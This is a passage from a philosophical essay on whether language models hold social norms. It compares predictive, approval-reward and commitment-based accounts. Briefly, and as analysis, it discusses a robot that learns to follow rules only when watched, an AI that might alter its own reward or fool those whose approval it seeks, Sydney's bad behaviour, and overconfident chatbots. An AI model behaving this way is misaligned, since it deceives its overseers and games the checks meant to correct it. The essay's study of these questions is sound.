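This leaves a gap on the point at issue in the dispute about prediction. Alice avoids what others disapprove of because people generally avoid it, and the people she learned this from did so because the people before them did. It seems that some people in the past must have stopped because they minded the disapproval. A defender could reply that people may inherit a practice without the motive that began it, as a child can learn French without the motives that first led humans to talk. That is possible, but it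 needs evidence about how children learn norms, and the theory is deliberately neutral on that.

Alice's hunger raises a similar difficulty. It enters the example as a sentence, "Alice is hungry", which makes eating likely because hungry people in texts usually eat. A real woman's hunger starts in her body, and would presumably make her eat even if she had never heard a story about food. The example shows how a predictor can act sensibly on a report of a want, but it takes the want itself as given.

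It is also unclear how literally to take the theory. In a footnote to the 2024 paper, Leibo and colleagues say that they don't regard this kind of talk as describing how humans "really are", and that a theory can be judged only by its usefulness. That is reasonable for simulating societies, but a simulation can reproduce human behaviour through a different mechanism. Anyone who argues that a base model holds norms because people hold theirs in the same way therefore needs the stronger claim that humans really do work like this.

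The theory best explains conformity by default, and it describes almost exactly what a commuter does when he joins the end of a line without thinking about it. It can also account for behaviour that looks like caring about a norm. A man who thinks of himself as someone who never pushes in will miss his train rather than jump the queue at the ticket window, because that is how such a person acts. A habitual queue-jumper who has decided to reform is harder to explain. His past behaviour suggests that he will push in again, and his new resolution is an explicit norm that conflicts with an implicit one, so the theory predicts that he will relapse. Often he will, but some people do reform, apparently by treating their own record as something to overcome. Leibo and colleagues could say that he has begun to think of himself as reformed, a role for which he has also seen many precedents. They would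 then have to explain why that self-description prevailed when the evidence favoured the other one.

### Felt obligation and the cost of surprise

In *The sense of should*, Theriault, Young and Barrett (2021) try to explain why people whose brains work by prediction would care what others expect. They assume that the brain predicts, that its prediction errors use energy, and that living things act in advance to avoid that energy use. The brain uses about a fifth of a resting adult's energy, most of it on signalling between neurons. On this account, neurons save energy by passing on only what the brain failed to predict, so the brain uses more energy in surprising surroundings.

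Other people are among the most surprising things in anyone's surroundings. Theriault and colleagues imagine a woman called Amelia and a man called Bob, each of whom is predicting the other:

|b_B − p_A| ∝ Δb_B ∝ ΔX_B ∝ |b_A − p_B|

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", and Δ means "the change in". In the last term, b_A is what Amelia does and p_B is what Bob predicted she would do, so the term is the size of his surprise. The surprise changes his internal model of the world, X_B, which changes his behaviour, b_B. Amelia's prediction of that behaviour, p_A, is now out of date, so the first term, her own error about Bob, increases. If she does what Bob expects, his model and behaviour stay the same, and she doesn't have to learn to predict him again.

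Surprise is arousing, and the arousal is often unpleasant, so over the years Amelia learns to feel uneasy before doing something that others don't expect. She doesn't have to calculate any of this. The unease is what Theriault and colleagues mean by a sense of should, and it is why people sit through a lecture when they need the toilet. Nobody has to punish them for leaving, because the punishment is one the brain "literally inflicts on itself". Theriault and colleagues don't think the feeling is innate, but they expect nearly everyone to acquire it through ordinary memory and association, after learning to predict other people and guess what those people expect.

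This fills part of the gap that Leibo and colleagues leave, because it gives a child who does not yet have a culture a reason to fit in with one. One problem is that "expect" can mean either predict or demand. Suppose Amelia always pushes in, and Bob is quite sure that she will do it again. According to the formula, queueing would surprise him, so she should feel obliged to push in. Most people would say that Bob predicts she will push in but demands that she queue, and that her obligation depends on what he demands. Leibo and colleagues' definition handles this case better, since Bob's disapproval counts against pushing in however often he has seen her do it.

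Some breaches of a norm have very predictable results. A man who cuts into a queue may know exactly what the others will mutter. Theriault and colleagues concede in a footnote that people can sometimes foresee how others will react to a breach, but say that conforming is usually the easier way to keep others predictable. Even if that is right, the sense that one shouldn't push in doesn't seem to fade as one gets better at predicting how others will react.

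They also limit their claim by distinguishing the sense of should from the wish for a good reputation and from moral obligation, as when someone tells a painful truth that nobody expected to hear. Their account also includes sources of motivation other than prediction. Amelia minds surprise because it feels bad and uses energy that her body needs for other things. A base model has no counterpart to this. A wrong guess in pretraining changes its weights, but the guess does not change the text, and the model has no reserves that it acts to protect.

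### Whether a predictor could want anything

Theriault and colleagues reject the idea that the brain's only aim is to reduce its prediction errors, because of the dark room problem. This is an objection to predictive processing, a family of neuroscientific theories on which the brain constantly compares the signals it predicted with those it receives. It can reduce the mismatch by revising the prediction or by acting to make the prediction true. If the brain did only this, its best plan would seem to be sitting in a dark, quiet room. As *The Dark Side of the Predictive Mind* (2015) puts the worry, one's simple predictions "of darkness and silence and lack of food" would all come true there.

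Alice would not retreat to a dark room. Her network produces the act that is likely for a person like her, not the act that would make her future easiest to predict, and people seldom sit in dark rooms for long. But according to *The Problems with Prediction*, the dark room problem is best thought of as a cluster of related concerns. One of these concerns, whether a prediction could ever move a creature to act without the help of a desire, does apply to Alice.

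Klein, in *What do predictive coders want?* (2018), argues that the problem is serious and that the proposed solutions either don't fit the evidence or require an impossible amount of computation. Junker, Bruineberg and Grünbaum, in *Predictive Minds Can Be Humean Minds* (2024), explain part of his reasoning. A creature that has a value for each possible action can choose between them by comparing values, but a creature that has only predictions needs an immense list of predictions of the form "when these conditions hold, I will do this".

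The usual reply to the dark room is that some predictions are stubborn. A person keeps predicting that her stomach will be full even when it is empty, so she can remove the error only by leaving the room to eat. In a later argument, which Junker and colleagues also report, Klein points out that a prediction stubborn enough to drive action will be too stubborn to change with new evidence. The prediction "when I am thirsty, I drink water" must survive long periods of thirst without water, or it would never get anyone to the tap. But it must change at once when the person hears that the water is contaminated. A creature with separate beliefs and desires avoids this difficulty because it can stop wanting tap water without changing its other beliefs.

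The philosopher Andy Clark replies that desires are themselves predictions, so one kind of state serves as both belief and desire. As Junker and colleagues describe his view, a woman who wants coffee predicts, against the evidence, that she is already drinking it, and her brain removes the error by getting her to the kitchen. How strongly she wants it depends on how much weight, or precision, her brain gives the prediction.

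Yon, Heyes and Press (2020), in *Beliefs and desires in the predictive brain*, doubt that a single state can serve as both a belief and a desire. When a man wants to pick up a mug, the same state cannot represent both where his hand is and where he wants it. Predictive theories also treat precision as zero-sum, so giving more weight to a prediction means giving less to sensory evidence. To reach for the mug, he would have to stop attending to where his hand is. But people watch their hands as they reach and correct the movement if something disturbs it. Addiction is another difficulty, since some addicts expect no pleasure from a drug and still feel compelled to take it. Yon and colleagues think predictive theories could accommodate desires by separating predictions about the world from predictions about possible actions, but the theories would then be less unified than their defenders hoped.

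Junker and colleagues argue that some of the predictive theories already include desires. In newer models, the agent scores each plan by how much it would learn and by how close the plan would bring it to its preferred outcomes, which the model stores in a separate table. An agent that prefers to see red but lives where everything is blue will learn to expect blue wherever it goes and still prefer red. The entries in the table may be called "prior beliefs", but they are desires by any ordinary standard, because they guide action and do not change when the agent learns about its surroundings.

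One could also try to have the agent learn its preferences from experience. Junker and colleagues describe simulations in which an agent comes to prefer whatever it observes most often. They imagine such an agent in an Italian village with one restaurant. It orders at random at first, notices that it has had spaghetti slightly more often than anything else, so orders it more often, and ends up eating spaghetti for the rest of its life. In some of the simulations, the agent met obstacles more often than its goal and learned to seek them out.

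This is absurd as an account of taste in food, since one bite can put a person off a dish. It is more plausible for some norms. People who grow up shaking hands probably prefer it mostly because it is what they have seen, and would have preferred bowing if they had seen that. But a person can also live for years in a town where everyone jumps the queue and still hate queue-jumping. Like the agent that prefers red, she predicts one thing and wants another, and her preference has survived a great deal of evidence about what people do. Leibo and colleagues could say that she remembers another town, or books in which people queued. That would explain where she got the idea of queueing, but not why she prefers it to what her neighbours do.

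A predictor usually leaves the dark room because of an expectation that it did not learn by watching others, such as the expectation of a full stomach. Kiverstein, Miller and Rietveld (2024), in *Desire and Motivation in Predictive Processing*, call the predictions that take priority in this way "first priors" and link them to feeling. The counterpart for norms might be an expectation of being welcome among other people that no amount of rejection could revise. A creature with that expectation would try to put things right whenever others showed disapproval, and the expectation would be hard to distinguish from a built-in desire for their approval.

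## The view that holding norms takes built-in social motivation

Steven Byrnes, the AI safety researcher who wrote *Foom & Doom 2*, thinks people have a built-in desire for approval. Without it, he argues, they could spend their lives watching others follow norms and never want to follow one themselves. He worries mostly about future AI systems that would learn from rewards, as he believes brains do. He explains this worry by comparing brains with language models, and the comparison gives a specific reason to think that the two come to follow norms in different ways.

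### Ahmed in the queue

Byrnes describes someone with no innate social drives watching a man called Ahmed queue for ice cream. She learns something about what Ahmed wants and believes, and she sees that he gets his ice cream after a few minutes and that nobody minds. Byrnes counts all this as "100% 'is', 0% 'ought'". She now knows that she could queue too, and she may do so if she already likes ice cream, just as she might take a short cut she saw someone else use. But nothing she has learned would make her reluctant to slip in at the front if she could do it without trouble.

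Understanding what the other people feel would make no difference. Byrnes points out that hunters and soldiers work out what their targets are thinking in order to kill them. The woman may know that the people behind Ahmed would be furious if she pushed in, and treat this as one more fact about the place, like the price of a cone.

Most people react differently. They feel sorry for Ahmed because he looks sad, or they decide that only losers buy ice cream at that window. Byrnes thinks such reactions come from innate drives to fit in and follow norms, and that they add a little "ought" to what people see. The "ought" doesn't always favour copying the other person, as the reaction about losers shows.

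Although Byrnes uses the language of Hume's law, his argument is about motivation, so it is closer to Hume's remark that knowing virtue is one thing and conforming the will to it another. An innate drive to fit in would make people want to queue without making it true that they should. Byrnes also rejects the idea that a creature will come to follow norms for their own sake because following them usually benefits it. If cooperating serves the creature's selfish interests in 95% of situations, he sees no reason to expect it to cooperate in the other 5% unless something else motivates it.

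### Two ways of copying

When the next letter in a pretraining text is "a", training makes the model more likely to output "a" in the same context. *Foom & Doom 2* calls this the "magical transmutation" of observations into behaviour, because Byrnes thinks nothing like it happens in a brain. When a girl watches a woman join a queue, her brain learns to predict sights and sounds. Byrnes sees no straightforward way to turn those predictions into the commands she must send to her own legs to join the queue herself. In a 2026 essay, *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (ASI is artificial superintelligence), he makes the same point about speech. Predicting what someone will say means predicting the sounds that will reach the ear, which are different from the commands to the larynx needed to speak. He concludes that "true" imitative learning is impossible in humans and animals.

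On this account, people copy each other because they want to, whether or not they are aware of it, and that desire ultimately comes from reward signals in the brain. This is why they copy selectively. A boy is more likely to take up skateboarding if someone he admires does it, and less likely if someone he despises does. A base model can continue a text about skateboarders without any such motive.

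If Byrnes is right, the theory of Leibo and colleagues leaves out a step, because a brain can't simply carry out its predictions, as Alice's does with the apple. A defender of predictive processing could answer that movement itself starts with a prediction, because the brain predicts the feeling of a moving leg and the body makes the prediction true. But the girl would still have to turn a prediction about the woman's legs into one about her own, and the defender would have to explain why she does this for some people and not others. Leibo and colleagues could say that she predicts what a person like herself would do, and that such a person doesn't copy people she despises. This works well enough for an adult who has seen many examples of contempt, but it is a weaker explanation of the contempt itself, which seems to be more than a prediction.

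People and models both learn norms by observing what others do, but this similarity isn't enough to show that models hold norms. People act on what they observe because they have a motive to, while a base model can produce the same conduct without one. The model might still have something like the motive, but its conduct alone doesn't establish that.

### Approval reward

In *Social drives 2* (2025), Byrnes tries to identify the drive that makes norms matter to people. He assumes that the brain has a reward function, a largely innate system that makes pain bad, eating when hungry good, and so on for dozens of other things. He argues that this function includes "approval reward", which gives people pleasure when their friends, or people they admire, seem to feel good about them or what they are doing, and displeasure when those people seem to feel bad about either. The signal is stronger the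 more the other person counts as a friend and the more the encounter matters. This would explain why thirteen-year-olds pick up the norms of seventeen-year-olds and ignore those of forty-year-olds or make a show of breaking them.

An earlier essay, *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, attributes this drive to a "compassion / spite circuit", which also makes people feel compassion for those they like and spite towards those they hate. The circuit, which Byrnes places in the hypothalamus and brainstem, is hypothetical. As far as he knows, nobody has yet found the groups of neurons that would register someone as a friend or an enemy.

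The broader idea that people have a basic motive to be accepted doesn't depend on this circuit, and other researchers proposed it long before. Leary and Gabriel (2022), in *The Relentless Pursuit of Acceptance and Belonging*, trace wide interest in it to a 1995 article in which Baumeister and Leary called the "need to belong" a fundamental human motivation. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, an essay that discusses Byrnes's work, suggests that evolution built many specialised training signals into the brain, though the essay isn't only about social signals.

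Byrnes thinks an ordinary reward for good behaviour would not have the same effect as approval reward. In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions* (2025), he imagines someone secretly pressing a reward button whenever they notice a robot following the rules. He expects the robot to learn to want people to notice it following the rules, so it could still break them when nobody is looking. Approval reward differs because thoughts, as well as events, can trigger it. For example, a man alone at a ticket barrier can imagine his friends watching him jump over it and find the thought slightly unpleasant.

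According to *Social drives 2*, people imagine how others see them almost constantly, perhaps ten thousand times a day, though the figure is a guess. When the imagined reaction is good, they feel pride. A teenager whose friends like baggy jeans feels a little pride when he puts on a pair, and a little more when he mocks a stranger in skinny ones. The feeling persists, at least at first, even when people are certain that nobody will find out. Byrnes compares this to sitting on a box with a giant spider inside and feeling anxious despite knowing that it can't get out. He concedes that the effect on what people do in secret may be very small.

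The same mechanism could explain why a habitual queue-jumper decides to reform, which is a difficult case for Leibo and colleagues. Byrnes imagines someone who likes both reading in bed and walking alone. If his friends admire walkers and find reading embarrassing, he will probably think of walking as what he really wants and of reading as a weakness. If his friends were bookish, he would think the reverse. Byrnes suggests this happens because thinking about oneself brings to mind how one looks to other people. The desires they would admire therefore feel better on reflection, and these are the desires that people use willpower to support. A queue-jumper who has come to admire people who wait could therefore be ashamed of his record, even though it is the best evidence of what he will do next.

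Approval reward also gives people a reason to enforce norms. If a woman's friends admire honesty, they will associate her with it when they see her criticise a liar. One reader objected that this works only where people already treat punishment as a sign of what the punisher values. Otherwise, punishing would win nobody approval, so the practice could never begin.

Byrnes replied that anger could have come first. Suppose one sister wants pizza, the other wants sushi, and their parents will buy only one. Each sister's preference threatens to spoil the other's evening, so they may get angry with each other even though no norm is involved. Once people notice that anger usually means someone dislikes what another person is doing, Carol can impress Doris, who values honesty, by getting angry with a liar. Byrnes admits that he hasn't worked out in detail how a rival comes to count as an enemy.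 Still, his account suggests how norm enforcement could have begun, which the theory of Leibo and colleagues does not try to explain.

Guilt is harder to explain this way. Sznycer (2019), in *Forms and Functions of the Self-Conscious Emotions*, treats pride, shame and guilt as adaptations with different functions. Pride encourages people to do what others value, and shame limits the damage when discreditable information gets out. Guilt makes people make amends when they have given too little weight to the welfare of someone who matters to them. The woman who steps back behind an old man who hasn't noticed her mistake may be feeling guilt in this sense, without considering what anyone thinks of her. Byrnes proposes a separate drive for concern about others' feelings, which he calls sympathy reward, and it probably explains her behaviour better. If so, caring about norms depends on at least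 two drives, and someone could have one without much of the other.

### Culture and ordinary reinforcement

In *Rethinking Norm Psychology*, the psychologist Cecilia Heyes argues against the theory that humans genetically inherit cognitive and motivational mechanisms specialised for processing rules. She defines normativity by behaviour, namely complying with norms, enforcing them and commenting on them, and offers an explanation based on cultural evolution. On a view like this, children may get from the people around them much of what other researchers attribute to their genes.

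However, approval reward responds to how other people seem to feel and isn't specialised for rules. It would equally make someone enjoy bringing good news or starting a fashion. Evidence against an inherited mechanism for processing rules therefore damages Byrnes's account less than the theory that Heyes criticises. Evidence that people have to learn to care how others feel about them would damage his account.

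A defender of innate drives could say that honesty is passed on somewhat differently from grammar. Every adult knows how to lie, so a culture that teaches honesty has to make people prefer it as well as know about it. Enforcement might do this, since people who lie lose friends and business. Cadenas (2023) makes a related proposal in *The Role of Social Reinforcement in Norm Transmission and Cultural Evolution*, arguing that from early in human history approval and disapproval worked as reinforcement and punishment, and so began to transmit norms. Reinforcement is an old system that many kinds of organism share, so this proposal seems to assume less than one that requires a new social circuit.

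How far this proposal competes with Byrnes's depends on why approval is reinforcing. If people find approval rewarding in itself, the proposal includes the drive he is looking for. If they value it only because it tends to bring food, help or safety, no social drive is necessary, but the motive should be fragile. Byrnes holds in *Social drives 1* (2025) that people unlearn a desire for something when that thing stops predicting reward. If a smile had only learned value, and each smile that brought nothing reduced that value by a tenth, about 12% would remain after twenty such smiles. People still seem to care what strangers think in towns they will never visit again, although old habits might explain some of this.

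Cadenas also uses "norm" to mean only a regularity in behaviour. In that sense, the office's habit of having coffee at ten is a norm, although nobody objects when a colleague skips it. Reinforcement can explain how a regularity spreads without explaining why people think departing from it is wrong.

### What language models copy

Byrnes mostly treats the niceness of present language models as real, rather than as the faked kindness of someone with no social drives, because the models are trained on text by people who have those drives. In that text, kind behaviour seldom turns into callous betrayal as soon as the situation changes, so a model that continues it will usually stay kind too. *Foom & Doom 2* even says that human-like desires, habits and beliefs "come along for the ride", because they underlie the behaviour that the model learns to produce.

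He kept to this position in 2026. *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* says that systems which learn by imitation are not ruthless by default, because the people they imitate are not. He expects ruthlessness from systems that get their abilities by searching for whatever actions achieve a goal. In July, *LLMs are still mostly powered by imitative learning, not RL* (2026) argued that today's models still owe most of their abilities to imitation, but that reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers dilutes the niceness that comes from imitation. There is a separate dispute over how much reinforcement learning adds to the models' abilities.

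The July essay also discusses Sydney, the chatbot that Microsoft released with its Bing search engine in 2023. Byrnes says that Sydney was trained without reinforcement learning, using only pretraining and further training on examples. It behaved badly, but he thinks it was crazy in a very human way. Sydney is an example of how imitation passes on resentment and spite as readily as kindness.

If desires come along with behaviour, the mechanism may matter less than the Ahmed example suggests. To predict how people react to a frown in thousands of different situations, a network might have to compute something that functions like minding the frown. Some readers of the February essay argued that imitation may already have given models something like social instincts. Byrnes partly agrees. In the discussion of the July essay, he says that a base model may continue "I'm cold" with a sentence about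 putting on a coat, which he considers "pretty goal-like" but not yet a true goal. Once the model can use tools, the same expectation can lead to actions that do pursue a goal.

The same could happen with norms. A base model may predict that someone who has pushed into a queue by mistake will apologise and go to the back. If a program used these predictions to control a robot in a real queue, the robot would correct its own breach, and might do so even to its own disadvantage if the people in the training text usually did. Judged by behaviour alone, that comes close to caring about the norm. In his December 2025 essay, Byrnes accepts that language models display, to some extent, behaviour typical of approval reward. He reports that pessimists consider it fake or brittle, and says he doesn't know whether they are right.

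Byrnes is more sceptical about whether models can copy how people change. In the discussion of the February essay, he says that a model can imitate Joe as he is today, or Joe after a month of learning category theory, a branch of mathematics. But he says it can't imitate the learning itself well enough to master a subject missing from its training data. He doesn't apply this to norms. If it applies, a model could write convincingly as a newcomer who pushes in or as a resident who never would, but years of the neighbours' disapproval would not turn it from one into the other. It could still respond to disapproval within a single conversation, because the disapproval would be part of the text.

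### Gaming an approval drive

If people care about norms because of social drives, developers might try to build such a drive into an AI system. Byrnes is interested in this but says that nobody knows how to do it, or whether it would be wise. One reader of the December essay worried that an AI might alter the part of itself that produces the reward, or find ways to fool the people whose approval it wanted. The reader noted that people can't easily edit their own brains, and that those who pretend to be something they are not usually get found out. Byrnes replied that he had similar strong concerns.

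Humans already game the drive to some extent. *Social drives 2* notes that powerful people surround themselves with flatterers, and that people whose friends dislike their interests may find new friends. Another reader of the December essay reported replacing the imagined person whose approval mattered with a fictional character they had chosen, and then feeling proud of selfish acts for the first time.

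These cases also create a difficulty for the theory, because they suggest that people can choose, within limits, whose approval matters to them. It is then less clear why someone would stick to a norm that all her friends have abandoned. Byrnes thinks that people who seem to rebel against prevailing norms nearly always get their norms from somewhere else, perhaps historical figures or film characters. That is plausible, but one can almost always find a suitable hero afterwards. Leibo and colleagues face much the same problem when they explain behaviour by memories that nobody has checked in advance.

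### Where the predictions differ

Both views predict that people will mostly do what those around them do, and both can explain why customs vary from place to place. Telling them apart would take a case in which a person could be moved by something she has never seen move others. One such case would be a child who has never seen anyone upset by disapproval. If people learn from others even how to respond to disapproval, as Leibo and colleagues suggest, she should have no particular reason to change her behaviour when her father frowns. If Byrnes is right, the frown should bother her anyway, provided she can tell what it means and cares about her father.

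A comparable experiment on a language model would not decide between the two views. Suppose developers removed from the training corpus every passage in which someone blushes, apologises or gives way after criticism. Both views imply that the resulting base model would show little reaction to criticism, since it could learn such reactions only from the text.

Adults who predict other people well but have weak social drives would provide a better test, and studies of psychopathy and of young children provide relevant evidence. If following norms took only prediction, such adults should follow them about as reliably as anyone else who had seen the same behaviour. Byrnes expects them to be able to describe the norms accurately and to follow them when it benefits them, but he would not expect them to take pride in doing so or to feel reluctant to jump a queue when they could get away with it.

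## The view that holding norms takes being answerable to others

Leibo and colleagues disagree with Byrnes about what happens in a person's head when she follows a norm, but both look for the norm there. Some philosophers think a normative commitment is instead a standing among people, rather like a debt. A woman who has promised to return a book on Friday still owes it then even if she forgets the promise, because what she owes depends on what she said and on who may complain if she doesn't return it. On this view, neither good predictions nor a built-in liking for approval would be enough to give anyone such a standing.

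### A promise to return a book

The American philosopher Robert Brandom gave the fullest account of this idea in *Making It Explicit* (1994). He describes conversation as a game of giving and asking for reasons, in which each player keeps score of the others. The score records what a speaker has bound herself to (her commitments) and which of those commitments she has good enough grounds for (her entitlements). *An I without a You?* summarises Brandom as holding that anyone who attributes one commitment to a speaker also attributes others that follow from it.

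Suppose Nadia borrows Tom's atlas and says she will bring it back on Friday. Tom now takes her to be committed to returning it then, and to not lending it to anyone who will keep it past Friday. He assumes that she is entitled to make the promise, so he tells Ruth she can have the atlas on Saturday. Ruth keeps score too, and she now takes him to have promised her the atlas.

Someone may challenge the promise before anything goes wrong. Ruth mentions that Nadia is flying to Lisbon on Thursday. Nadia is still committed, but it now looks as if she wasn't entitled to promise the atlas for Friday, and Tom may ask her about it. If she says her sister will bring the atlas, he can keep relying on her, but if she has no answer, he should warn Ruth.

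Friday passes and the atlas doesn't arrive. Nadia might offer an excuse, such as a burst pipe that kept her at home. She might deny that she broke the promise, saying that Tom told her on Wednesday that Monday would do. Their scores then differ, and they have to settle what he said. Or she might admit that she forgot, apologise, and drive the atlas over to Ruth that evening. If she only shrugs, Tom will probably not lend her anything again.

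Tom may have been sure from the start that Nadia would be late, because she always is, but neither his prediction nor her record changes her obligation to keep her promise. This avoids the difficulty that Theriault and colleagues face with the two meanings of "expect".

It is less clear that keeping score explains the "ought" in a promise. Brandom compared commitment and entitlement to obligation and permission. Laurier (2009) argues in *Making "Reasons" Explicit* that this comparison cannot be right, and doubts that commitment in Brandom's sense is normative at all. A library's computer also records loans, calculates due dates and blocks late borrowers' cards, but presumably it doesn't hold that anyone should return books. For scorekeeping to be more than this, the scorekeepers may have to care about the score, and something like Byrnes's social drives could be why they do.

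### Taking part in a norm

*Norm Participation Grounds Language*, a 2022 paper by the computational linguist David Schlangen, applies similar ideas to language models. Its main example is a person who sees a tiger and wants to tell a friend about it in English. She *ought* to say "there is a tiger", and others can challenge this in two ways. They can say the rule doesn't apply because the animal is only a large tabby cat, or they can question the rule itself by asking "Says who?" A program that has learned to caption pictures may use the word "tiger" just as people do, yet be unable to take part in either argument.

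People often have small arguments of this kind. Schlangen cites a study of several languages in which speakers tried to repair a misunderstanding about once every 1.4 minutes. In another study, about half of the attempts to communicate by infants aged twelve to eighteen months led to some repair.

One might reply that a sufficiently accurate program would never need correcting, so nobody could tell whether it was participating or only conforming. Schlangen answers that this assumes there is a single correct set of norms and that the training data contain it. No collection of examples settles which plants are weeds, and in 1893 the US Supreme Court had to decide that tomatoes were vegetables for tax purposes. Similarly, the people in a queue partly decide whether a man who left to fill in a form keeps his place, and even perfect knowledge of past queues might not settle the question.

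The systems Schlangen had in mind, such as GPT-3, were poor at this sort of exchange. Current models give reasons when someone asks "Says who?", and often change their answer if the user offers better reasons. His case therefore now depends more on the paper's other argument, that a system cannot "suffer the consequences" of what it says, so the organisation that deploys it must take on the commitments.

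### Responding to a norm and owning it

In *Do LLMs Speak?*, Leighton argues that models can already take a real part in language. In his example, a user asks what Paris is known for, gets an answer about the Eiffel Tower, and explains that he meant Paris, Texas. The model apologises and describes the Texan town. Leighton attributes this to norm-sensitivity, the ability to track norms and adjust when someone points out a breach.

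In his view, models lack norm-responsibility, the capacity to recognise one's statements as one's own commitments and to be accountable for them. A model that gives Sydney as the capital of Australia will apologise when a user corrects it, but it may give the same answer in a new conversation. It may also conclude in one conversation that an action is right and in another that it is wrong, without any pressure to reconcile the two. By contrast, if Nadia has promised the atlas to both Tom and Ruth for the same evening, she has to let one of them down and explain why, because both promises are hers.

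Leighton doesn't think recent additions to models change this. Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer, and some can look up what they said in earlier sessions. He regards both as more text for the model to condition on. He writes that "retrieval is not ownership" because a model may repeat or disown an old statement depending on what the current context makes likely.

He is not quite consistent about how deep the gap goes. He limits his claim to current systems and says that they lack an architecture for keeping commitments, which sounds like something engineers could build. But he also says that better training will not overcome the gap, because the gap marks the conceptual difference between a tool and an agent. Researchers could test for a mechanism that ties later statements to earlier ones, if that is what models lack. But if they lack self-consciousness, it is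 hard to see how a model could show in conversation that it had any.

Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, avoids this problem by basing the criterion on a speaker's position in a practice. On his account, to undertake a commitment is to be in a position where others can challenge and sanction you, and where you bear the consequences if they withdraw your entitlements. He argues that only the people in a conversation with a language model are in that position. They alone decide whether an output is correct, they answer for acting on it, and it has no standing until they take it up. A more capable model would be more persuasive, but its position would be the same. He says that even the conventions Ashery and colleagues saw emerge among groups of models become norms only if people at some stage treat them as norms.

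Suppose a library's chatbot tells a reader that it will hold an atlas for her until Friday. She comes in on Friday and finds that someone else has borrowed it. The chatbot can apologise as well as any librarian, but her complaint is against the library, and the staff have to find her another copy. Leighton would divide the responsibility among the developers, who chose the training, the library, which chose to use the model for reservations, and perhaps the reader, who chose to rely on it.

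Chatbots can also mislead by sounding too sure. *Saying More Than They Know* (2026), which proposes a way to measure this, uses Brandom's account to explain the harm. When a text calls an effect large and the evidence settled, readers feel free to draw further conclusions from it. If the claim was stronger than the evidence allowed, those conclusions are unsound too, and the speaker never has to answer for them.

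A purely positional criterion has the awkward consequence that other people decide who holds norms. In the town where servants must wait until every householder has been served, the householders might scold a servant for pushing in and refuse to listen to her reasons. It would be strange to conclude that she has no commitments. A defender could reply, probably correctly, that the servants hold one another to account. But a castaway who keeps a promise to a dead friend has nobody to answer to, and she seems committed as well.

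Fenoglio leaves open whether future institutions could give an artificial system the standing he describes, but he denies that we can infer that a system has this standing from how well it performs.

### Answering to oneself

The view deals better with the castaway if people can be answerable to themselves, since she can hold herself to her promise. In a 1971 essay on freedom of the will, Harry Frankfurt described an addict who wants a drug and also wants not to be moved by that desire. Frankfurt thought that having wishes about one's own will is essential to being a person. Christine Korsgaard puts more weight on reasons. She holds that people can step back from an impulse, ask whether it gives them a good reason to act, and regulate what they do accordingly. She calls this normative self-government. The castaway may feel like breaking her promise, decide that her friend's death doesn't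 excuse doing so, and keep it.

Fleig-Goldstein (2026), in *Meta-Reflective Capacities, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI*, uses this tradition to ask when an AI system could be responsible for what it does. He argues that good behaviour can't be the test, because an agent can be accountable for breaking a norm only if it has broken it. A driver who is committed to the rules of the road and runs a red light deserves blame, whereas a machine with no such commitment is just incompetent and needs repair. He takes from Akeel Bilgrami the idea that a commitment involves being ready to criticise oneself, or accept criticism, and to try to do better. Being disposed to acquire a disposition is not enough, since someone may be disposed to become a compulsive user of social media without thinking that she ought to.

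Such a commitment is hard to detect in a machine. Fleig-Goldstein doubts that looking for beliefs inside the network will help much, partly because probes that seemed to identify what a model held true failed on something as simple as negated sentences. He proposes a behavioural test, which he calls meta-reflection. A system passes if, when its limitations change, it changes its strategy so that it still performs as well as its resources allow. He argues that this capacity is necessary and sufficient for a normative commitment, and that the limitations under which it breaks down show how strong the commitment is.

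If Nadia's memory began to fail, for instance, she might start keeping a list of borrowed books by the front door. Someone who had returned books only because she happened to remember them would return fewer. Developers could test the library's chatbot similarly by reducing how much of a conversation it can take in and seeing whether it begins to write down what it has promised.

Such a test would give some evidence of how firmly a system pursues an aim. But a burglar with failing eyesight will also adapt, perhaps by switching to better-lit houses, and he need not think it would be wrong to give up burglary. Fleig-Goldstein says he is making an empirical claim about which systems have commitments, not defining the word. To check that claim, though, we would need another way to tell which systems have them.

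### Norms that keep developing

In *The Specification Trap*, Austin Spizzirri argues that a system must keep forming and revising its values with other people, and that current training prevents this. He objects to what he calls closure, the point at which a statement of values stops changing in response to the activity it governs. He argues separately that preference data cannot show what people ought to prefer.

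In one of his examples, an assistant learns during training that consent means explicit approval. Once in use, it builds such a rapport with people that they approve things they would otherwise have refused. The word "consent" now covers two different things, which the assistant could not have learned to distinguish in training because the situation didn't yet exist. People would then argue about what consent should require, but a system with fixed concepts could only keep applying the old one.

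A follower of Korsgaard might suggest teaching the model to reflect instead of giving it a list of values. Spizzirri replies that philosophers disagree about how this reflection should work and what it would conclude, so developers would have to settle on one fixed procedure, which would also be a form of closure.

He also does not think that more frequent updates would help. Periodic retraining replaces "one dead snapshot with a fresher dead snapshot", and the model pursues a fixed target between updates. Changing the weights continuously while people use the model keeps its parameters current, but the changes still serve an objective fixed in advance. Learning within a conversation changes only the network's temporary activity, so the next conversation starts from the same weights. He wants a system whose dealings with people make up its values, rather than supplying data about them. It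 would talk with people who hold norms, face the real consequences of its actions, join in moral arguments that can change, and be able to revise the concepts it uses in them.

Pock, Ye and Moore (2023), in *LLMs grasp morality in concept*, describe how a child slowly builds up an idea of fairness and then uses it by protesting "That's unfair!" Her idea keeps changing as she uses it, whereas training and use are separate stages for a language model, except when text written by models is included in later training data. LaCroix (2024), in *The Linguistic Dead Zone of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial*, points out that by having children, people have always produced intelligent agents whom they cannot fully control and whose values may differ from their own. He argues that parents manage to pass on subtle norms largely because they can talk with their children, and that AI systems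 will need linguistic communication too if their values are to match ours reliably.

Spizzirri counts a system as closed if both its objective and its concepts are fixed, and as open only if it can revise both. If Byrnes is right, people are neither closed nor open, because their concepts change throughout their lives but their reward function is largely innate and arguing with other people won't change it. Either Byrnes is wrong about the brain, or a creature can hold norms while its basic objective stays fixed. In the second case, we can't conclude much from the fact that a model was trained on a fixed objective, and what matters is whether its concepts and habits can keep changing.

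Spizzirri accepts that an open system would bring its own dangers, since its values might drift from ours or someone might manipulate it. He thinks these dangers are more manageable because people could watch the system develop, as they watch children, and step in. But he has no test yet for telling real responsiveness to reasons from a good simulation, and he admits that the rules for this oversight could themselves become closed.

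### Children, memory and standing roles

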